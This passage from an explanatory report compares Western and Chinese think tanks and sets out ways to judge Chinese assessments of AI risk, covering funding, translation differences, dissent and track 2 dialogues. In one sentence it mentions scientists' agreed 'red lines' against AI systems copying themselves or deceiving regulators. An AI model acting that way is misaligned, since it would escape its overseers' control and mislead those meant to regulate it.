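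Private donors can apply pressure as well. In 2017 *The New York Times* reported that New America, a Washington think tank, had parted with Barry Lynn and his team of anti-monopoly researchers after Lynn praised a European fine on Google. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Schmidt's family foundation. New America denied that Google was behind the decision. Schmidt is on CSET's list of donors for 2025, with a gift of between $100,000 and $999,999.

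### Rivals who can publish the opposite

Lynn's team continued its work as the Open Markets Institute, with other donors. Its survival is the best reply to the argument that Western think tanks are as captive as Chinese ones. A Western funder can push a critic out of one institute, but the critic can join or found another and publish the same thing there. When the Chinese authorities banned Unirule, its economists could not simply reopen it under a new name with a new sponsor.

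A researcher who moves may lose a salary, a security clearance or access to data, and some subjects, possibly including AI policy, have few funders. Open Philanthropy helped create CSET and was among the largest donors to CNAS. In May 2025 it also gave RAND $2.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, partly on a new centre for China studies, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy worked on the CSET grant and recommended the gift to RAND. CSET gave CNAS at least $250,000 in 2022–23.

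Three apparently separate American institutes therefore share a donor with strong views on the dangers of AI. There is no sign that the donor dictated any of their findings, but if all three agree about AI risk, their agreement should not count as three independent opinions. Researchers who think the danger is exaggerated could seek money from technology companies or other foundations.

Competing think tanks can also have the same customer. Congress once required an independent analysis of a plan to buy F-22 fighters over several years, after a possible conflict of interest had tainted a review by another federally funded centre. RAND estimated that the plan would save about $411 million, compared with the Air Force's own estimate of $225 million, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. RAND's higher estimate may well have been right, but the Air Force had been paying RAND for decades.

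Western institutes contradict each other on whether China is racing towards AGI. CSET reported in 2025 that China was "aggressively pursuing" AGI in several ways. It had hosted the chairman of the House of Representatives' China committee and helped to inform the committee's work on chip exports, so it had a receptive audience for such warnings. The Carnegie Endowment and Kulacki thought Beijing had other priorities. An American official who distrusts one assessment can easily read the others.

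Chinese scholars also disagree in public, for instance over how long American pressure will last, but they mostly argue about how to reach the leadership's goals or how to interpret what foreigners are doing. When Wang Jisi's report on the technology gap disappeared, no rival institute could safely have built a campaign around its conclusions.

The two systems differ most in that no single organisation in the West controls all the funders, appointments and publishers, so a finding that one institute suppresses can come from another. Western institutes still often have one dominant funder, ministers or donors sometimes influence who leads them, and some of their work is secret. The second-largest difference is in the right to publish, because Chinese institutes do publish unwelcome facts but have less protection when a leader objects. The difference in appointments is large for RAND and CSET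 but smaller for ASPI. Of the four, the number of funders is the least useful for telling the two systems apart.

### Should private funding be the test?

Hayward (2018) argues in *The Rise of China's New-Type Think Tanks* that this comparison starts from the wrong standard, because Western observers treat private funding as the mark of independence and dismiss Chinese institutes for lacking it. Hayward thinks the institutes are better understood as part of a state in which ministries, regions and business interests compete for influence over policy. Hayward spent three years as a researcher at a leading Beijing think tank and interviewed colleagues there and elsewhere.

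Hayward's main worry is that private money would give businesses control of think tanks. Even if companies never interfere with drafts, they are unlikely to fund an institute that defends migrant workers or peasants against developers. Chinese scholars have long debated this danger. Some want more donors so that no single one dominates. Others would keep most institutes inside the state but spread them across agencies and regions. Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist, calls this an "internal ideas market", which private institutes would supplement.

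Hayward sees Unirule the same way. It reportedly took more than 2 million yuan from overseas in 2008 and had close ties to the Cato Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for free markets and favours privatising China's rural land. Hayward accepts that the government was censoring Unirule, but thinks Western coverage missed real fears among Chinese scholars about corporate power. Hayward's article appeared before the authorities closed Unirule in 2019.

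Several of Hayward's interviewees also saw a benefit in secrecy, because they thought confidential reports let them criticise policy freely. One prominent scholar described urging top leaders to deal with corruption in the Politburo, which would have looked like a personal attack if said openly.

Hayward is right that private funding can restrict an institute, as New America showed when it broke with a scholar who had criticized Google. ASPI shows that a state-owned institute can argue with its government. Hayward's approach is also a sensible way to judge how useful a think tank is to Chinese leaders, because a report that never reaches the public may still stop a bad policy.

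It is less helpful to someone who has only the published text. The scholar's warning about corruption may have been brave and effective, but outsiders could not have learned of it at the time or checked whether it was correct. An internal market also lets the leaders decide which ideas win. If they all share a mistaken belief about, say, how quickly China can replace American chips, an institute inside the system has no one else to persuade.

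Hu Angang, who headed a national high-end think tank at Tsinghua, also treated the ability to publish independently as a test of a think tank's independence. His other two tests were whether it can choose its topics and carry out the research itself. By Hayward's account, Chinese think tanks could choose from a list of more than 100 commissioned topics and pursue other research separately. They would therefore pass much of Hu's test on topics, but would fail part of his test on publication because of the limits on publishing commissioned work.

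Fear of corporate influence is a good reason to make institutes name their donors and to fund other institutes that can challenge their arguments. Closing Unirule did neither, and keeping institutes inside the state does not prevent corporate influence, as CAICT's testing work shows.

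## How to read a Chinese assessment of AI

A Chinese institute's report on AI might show what its experts believe, what the government wants people to hear, or how capable and dangerous AI systems really are. It is rarely equally good evidence for all three. Six questions help to work out what it is worth:

1. Which body supervises the institute, and who commissioned the text?
2. In what language did the text appear, and for whom?
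3. Does the claim follow the official line of that month?
4. Does the author gain or risk anything by making it?
5. Can outsiders check the data?
6. Do institutes under rival ministries agree?

### Working through the questions

An institute's website or budget usually lists its supervising body. It is harder to find out who commissioned a paper, but forewords, acknowledgements and project numbers can help. Commissioned findings need permission to appear in public, so publication suggests that the customer did not object. It also helps to match the institute to the subject. CAICT is a good guide to what the industry ministry wants, but a weaker one to the plans of the CAC, which regulates AI models.

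A text written in Chinese for Chinese readers is less likely to be a message to foreigners. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* applies this test to three senior scientists, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. Most of their warnings appeared in Chinese on local platforms, many in speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so they were probably not meant to make China look careful to foreigners. Official documents give a similar picture. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in the original languages. To focus on positions meant for domestic audiences, they left out think tank reports and international declarations. They still found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, though they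 collected the documents in April 2024.

The official line can shift within days, as it did in September 2026. On 14 September foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to American warnings about AI by criticising "fearmongering". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that a China Daily editorial the same day called American executives' proposals to moderate AI development a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. Ten days later Xi met Trump in Washington, and China Daily ran *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). By 28 September Guo was calling talks with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

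These positions are compatible, since Beijing can oppose an American-led slowdown and still want talks. But a scholar who urged cooperation on AI risk would have been slightly at odds with the official line on the 14th and fully in agreement with it by the 24th. Journal articles can take months to appear, so it helps to check the official line both when the author wrote and when the article came out. Where the leadership has not settled on a position, experts have more room to say what they think.

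Authors sometimes have commercial interests. Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor who has long warned that neural networks are hard to control, is also chief scientist at RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, though his warnings may still be right. Spending is a useful check on sincerity. Huang, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, but his academy has not produced much safety research. Zhou has similarly complained that safety gets less investment than development, and his Shanghai AI Laboratory is among the Chinese institutions that do the most safety work.

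In CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University describes the usual form of texts by "state-adjacent experts" on a new technology. These texts explain the technology's features, weigh the gains against the risks, and recommend how the authorities should guide it. Because the form requires a list of dangers, readers learn less from its presence than from which dangers the author ranks first and what the author would give up to avoid them.

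If outsiders can check a claim, the author's motives matter much less. Anyone could repeat CAICT's test of named cloud platforms, but not its test of hallucination rates, because the models are unnamed. Even accurate data can mislead if the institute chose which results to publish.

Agreement between CAICT and CCID means little because they share a ministry. Ministries with different jobs often stress different things. On the weekend before Guo complained of fearmongering, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six principal risks from AI, including a threat to China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen called for tighter government oversight and named American models as new cyber risks, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. The essay doesn't mention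 human extinction, as Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. A security ministry has an interest in more oversight, and diplomats have one in rejecting American criticism.

If institutes under different ministries agree, their conclusion is more likely to reflect the evidence. But the Party oversees them all and may have given them the same instructions, so agreement is most convincing on a detail that no instruction would have covered, such as a test result.

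The table applies the questions to an essay that CICIR published on 13 May 2026, the day Trump's visit to Beijing began. Concordia AI's newsletter summarised it in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The essay warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social problems.

| Question | Answer for the CICIR essay | What it suggests |
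|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and commissioner | Ministry of State Security; commissioner unknown | The ministry probably did not object |
| Audience | Timed for the summit, so probably partly foreign | It may be a diplomatic message |
| Official line | *People's Daily* had just called AI safety a challenge shared with the US | It reveals little about private views |
| Gain or risk | No obvious risk | It reveals little about private views |
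| Data | Cites the International AI Safety Report and the American model Mythos | Check those sources instead |
| Other institutes | Scholars at Tsinghua and Fudan also listed loss of control as a subject for cooperation | Agreement is broad, but all of them wrote for the same summit |

The essay is weak evidence that CICIR's analysts fear losing control of AI, but better evidence that the institute, which is under the security ministry, could raise the subject in public.

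### Comparing the Chinese and English versions

Official English versions often differ from the Chinese. Mokry (2022), in *What is Lost in Translation?*, compared 91 Chinese foreign policy speeches and documents from 2013 to 2019 with their official translations and found differences in more than half. In *What's Lost in Translation?*, a summary of this research in China Focus, she cites the 2017 Party Congress report, in which the government intends to accelerate the transformation of global governance in the Chinese version but has only encouraged its evolution in the English one. In 70 percent of the differences that changed the meaning, the Chinese version signalled more ambitions that conflicted with existing international rules.

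A reader who knows no Chinese can still make this comparison by running the Chinese text through a translation program, setting the result beside the official English paragraph by paragraph, and marking whatever is missing, added or stronger. Mokry found that Google Translate revealed about 95 percent of the differences in meaning and DeepL about 97 percent. She studied government statements, so the Chinese and English versions of think tank reports may differ more or less often.

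CnAISDA's name is a short example from AI:

| | Name |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 |
| Literal translation | China AI Development and Safety Research Network |
| Official English | China AI Safety and Development Association |

Besides putting safety first, CnAISDA's English name drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association". The Chinese name is more accurate, since Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes CnAISDA as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. The English name makes it sound more like the foreign institutes it was meant to meet. DigiChina found that a list of events in Paris labelled it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", and some journalists then called it China's AI safety institute.

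The double meaning of *anquan*, "safety" and "security", causes confusion even when nobody intends it. The law firm Morrison Foerster translates the title of the same September 2026 framework as both "Security Governance" and "Safety Governance" on one page. Someone who searched for only one of these terms could miss sources that use the other.

The English version can sometimes be a better guide than the Chinese one, however. Bell (2022), in *‘Translators and traitors’*, argues that the foreign ministry's English statements may be closer to what its diplomats tell other governments, because the Chinese ones are meant more for the public at home. Which version to trust depends on whether the reader wants to know about domestic politics or diplomacy.

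Accurate translations can also give a distorted picture if translators choose an unusual set of texts. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* examined 335 texts from the Interpret: China project and found that the selection shapes readers' image of China more than any systematic mistranslation does. A translator looking for texts on strategic competition will find plenty, and foreign readers who rely on translations won't see the rest.

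### How much a statement should change a reader's mind

Suppose the experts at 1,000 of 2,000 institutes hold a certain view (these numbers are invented). A reader who picks an institute at random should start with a 50 percent probability that its experts hold that view.

| What the reader sees | Institutes where experts hold the view | Institutes where they don't | Chance that the experts hold it |
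|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that fits the official line | 600 | 500 | 55% |
| A statement against the line | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| The same, if officials also plant such statements | 80 | 35 | 70% |
| No statement against the line, without planting | 950 | 995 | 49% |

When a view fits the official line, 60 percent of the institutes that hold it publish it, but so do 50 percent of those that don't hold it. If there are 1,000 institutes in each group, 600 of the 1,100 that publish the view hold it, or 55 percent, so readers learn almost nothing about whether an institute holds the view from seeing it published.

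An institute that publishes a view contradicting the Party line probably believes it. Suppose 1,000 institutes hold such a view and 1,000 don't. If 5 percent of those that hold it dare to publish it, and 0.5 percent of the others publish it without believing it, then 50 of the 55 institutes that publish the view believe it. Publication therefore raises the chance that an institute holds the view from 50 percent to 91 percent.

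Suppose officials also arrange for 3 percent of institutes in each group to publish the dissenting view, perhaps to impress foreigners. That adds 30 statements to each column, and the chance falls to 80 out of 115, or 70 percent. Even this small amount of planting lowers the chance sharply because sincere dissent is so rare. If officials planted statements at 10 percent of institutes, the chance would be only 59 percent.

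An institute's silence is very weak evidence that it doesn't hold the dissenting view. Even without planting, 95 percent of the institutes that hold the view say nothing, so silence lowers the reader's estimate that an institute holds it only from 50 to 49 percent.

Further statements change the estimate only if they are independent. If a second institute whose experts hold the same views independently repeats the official line, the estimate rises from 55 to 59 percent, but it stays at 55 if both institutes were following one instruction.

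The starting estimate matters too, because a reader who began at 10 percent would reach only 53 percent after seeing a statement against the party line that was not planted. Nobody knows the real rates for Chinese institutes, so the example shows which facts matter rather than how far to trust a particular text. The example also covers only what experts believe, and they could all be wrong.

### Three readings of a dissenting voice

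MERICS offers three ways to understand a Chinese scholar who departs from the official line:

- Courage: the scholar believes it and accepts the risk.
- Tolerated dissent, which MERICS calls "useful contrarianism": the authorities allow the criticism because it helps them abroad or lets them manage opinion at home.
- Assigned dissent, or "designated contrarianism": the authorities arrange the criticism, for instance to make a friendly voice more credible.

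Its examples are two scholars who wrote about the war in Ukraine: Feng Yujun of Fudan University, a critic of Russia's invasion, and Zhou Bo, a former senior colonel now at CISS. Zhou wrote in the *Financial Times* and the *South China Morning Post* that China was restraining Russia from steps such as using nuclear weapons. He also presented China's position as consistent with non-alignment.

Zhou's articles differ from the official line mainly by making China look more distant from Russia, which could help Beijing in Europe. They also appeared in English, outside the mainland. This makes it more plausible that Beijing tolerated or assigned the dissent, although Zhou may believe every word. Feng's criticism is harder to explain as a favour to Beijing, though it too may have been useful abroad.

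Punishment would be the best evidence that a scholar showed courage, especially if the scholar lost a post or could no longer publish. Finding the same argument in Chinese texts from before it was diplomatically useful would also help. MERICS adds that courage is more likely if the scholar lacks the standing that offers protection.

If officials were only tolerating a prominent critic, censors might leave that critic alone while deleting the same argument by lesser-known authors, or silence the critic once diplomacy changed. The best evidence that officials had assigned an argument would be a leaked instruction or a participant's later account. Several authors suddenly using the same new phrases would be weaker evidence.

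MERICS also suspects that dissent was assigned when it always comes from the same author. That is a poor test, because a scholar with firm convictions would also dissent repeatedly. A dissenter keeping their job is weak evidence too, since a brave scholar may have been lucky. The removal of Peking University's report on the technology gap somewhat suggests that it was not assigned, because officials would have had little reason to order a text and then take it down.

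Readers who only want to know what a scholar thinks don't need to know whether the scholar's dissent took courage or was tolerated, because it is sincere either way. Only assigned dissent is like the planted statements in the example above. The difference between courage and tolerance matters more for predicting policy, since Beijing may tolerate a critic because nobody in power is listening.

### How Western readers go wrong

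Some readers wrongly treat every Chinese text as government policy. Law professors at several universities wrote the text that CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, but CSET's web page introduces it as "a preliminary draft of China’s proposed AI Law", which sounds like a government bill. In the full translation, CSET (2024) names the professors and gives the source as a university institute's social media account.

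CSET's web page gives the Chinese title, which labels the text a scholars' draft, and mentions that it had circulated among legal scholars. A hurried reader could still easily mistake it for an official draft. Trivium China's *The potential impact of China’s draft AI laws* (2024) was clearer, describing this and a rival text as unofficial "mock drafts".

China has yet to pass a unified AI law, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, so scholars' drafts of one are still only proposals. China's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed an AI law as in preparation, but the 2025 plan replaced it with a vaguer promise of legislation for AI's "sound development", according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI law recent developments*. Scholars' drafts are still worth reading because some feed directly into legislation, as DigiChina's *Forum* on an earlier proposal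 explains. Siddiqui and colleagues included two such drafts in their comparison but identified them as proposals and explained why they had made an exception.

The opposite mistake is to treat an institute's text as free expert opinion. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, a news report from May 2026, is a mild example. It quotes Sun Chenghao of CISS, who suggested keeping disputes over chip exports out of the AI talks to improve the atmosphere. The report gives Sun's title and university correctly but does not mention that CISS does research for the foreign ministry, whose spokesman appears in the same article. Sun's suggestion is sensible and may well be sincere, and short news reports often leave out American experts' ties too, but readers should know about this connection because the ministry is one of those involved.

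English-language sources from China can cause the same problem. Concordia's newsletter introduced CICIR as one of China's oldest and most respected foreign policy think tanks, without mentioning the Ministry of State Security. In a clearer Western case outside AI, MERICS notes that the Center for China and Globalization, which calls itself independent, often gets privileged access to European officials.

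Western readers also assume that a Chinese discussion doesn't exist because they haven't heard of it. At a congressional hearing in June 2025, the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken suspected that there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks of AI, and worried that the United States would therefore move too slowly. But Chinese scientists had been discussing these risks in public for years, mostly in Chinese. Even if they hadn't, their silence would have been weak evidence that they weren't worried.

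Dismissing Chinese texts as propaganda can do just as much harm. According to The Loop's *Lost in translation*, Western governments were late to notice China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips, although Chinese sources had signalled it long before. Chinese sources also disagree with one another, and a study that finds them unanimous has probably examined too few. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes Chinese experts who see wasted resources in the AI boom, and notes that studies of the US-China race often overlook such debates.

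### What dialogues add

Foreigners can also question Chinese experts directly in track 1.5 dialogues, which mix officials with outside experts, or track 2 dialogues, which involve only outside experts. For example, they can ask an author what *anquan* means in a particular paper.

Conversations can also reveal facts no document contains, such as the link between CnAISDA and the NDRC that Sheehan heard about. David Edelman has taken part in Brookings' talks with Tsinghua for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he reports hearing from Beijing that AI is moving faster than the government can keep up. He also heard real concern from Chinese participants about AI and biological weapons. Such admissions are useful when several participants make them separately, but outsiders have to take Edelman's word for what was said.

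Some dialogues produce a joint text. Four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing ended with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), which lists the members of both delegations. Scientists in another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, agreed on "red lines" that included AI systems copying themselves or deceiving regulators. A joint text shows the wording both sides could accept, which may leave out some of what each side believes.

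Dialogues are most likely to mislead because of who is chosen to take part. Sheehan warns that the Chinese best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, and that powerful people often lack the experience or desire to talk. MERICS finds that think tanks that actively support government positions increasingly dominate these meetings, and that official talking points apply there too. A foreigner may therefore mistake a good understanding of a few English-speaking scholars for an understanding of the government.

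Governments can also disown whatever the participants say. Edelman sees this "total deniability" as an advantage, because it lets experts explore ideas before governments commit themselves. But it also makes an encouraging conversation poor evidence that policy will change.

The official AI talks of 2024 show that discussion between experts does not ensure that officials will want to discuss the same things. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks had been running for years by then, but Ryan Hass, another participant, calls the official meeting "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

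Most outsiders know these meetings only from the organisers' accounts. *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization* (Thornton and Sparkman, 2026), the American organiser's summary of a May 2026 dialogue, reports that both sides saw stabilisation as the most realistic goal. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) relied on China's state broadcaster for its account of a track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026. People who run dialogues also have an interest in finding them worthwhile. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, for example, called 2026 a much better time for official talks than 2024, and he convenes track 2 dialogues.

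What a participant hears is therefore best used as a lead to check elsewhere. If a Chinese expert privately describes a risk as urgent, the next step is to look for the same concern in Chinese-language standards, budgets or research from an institute that did not attend.
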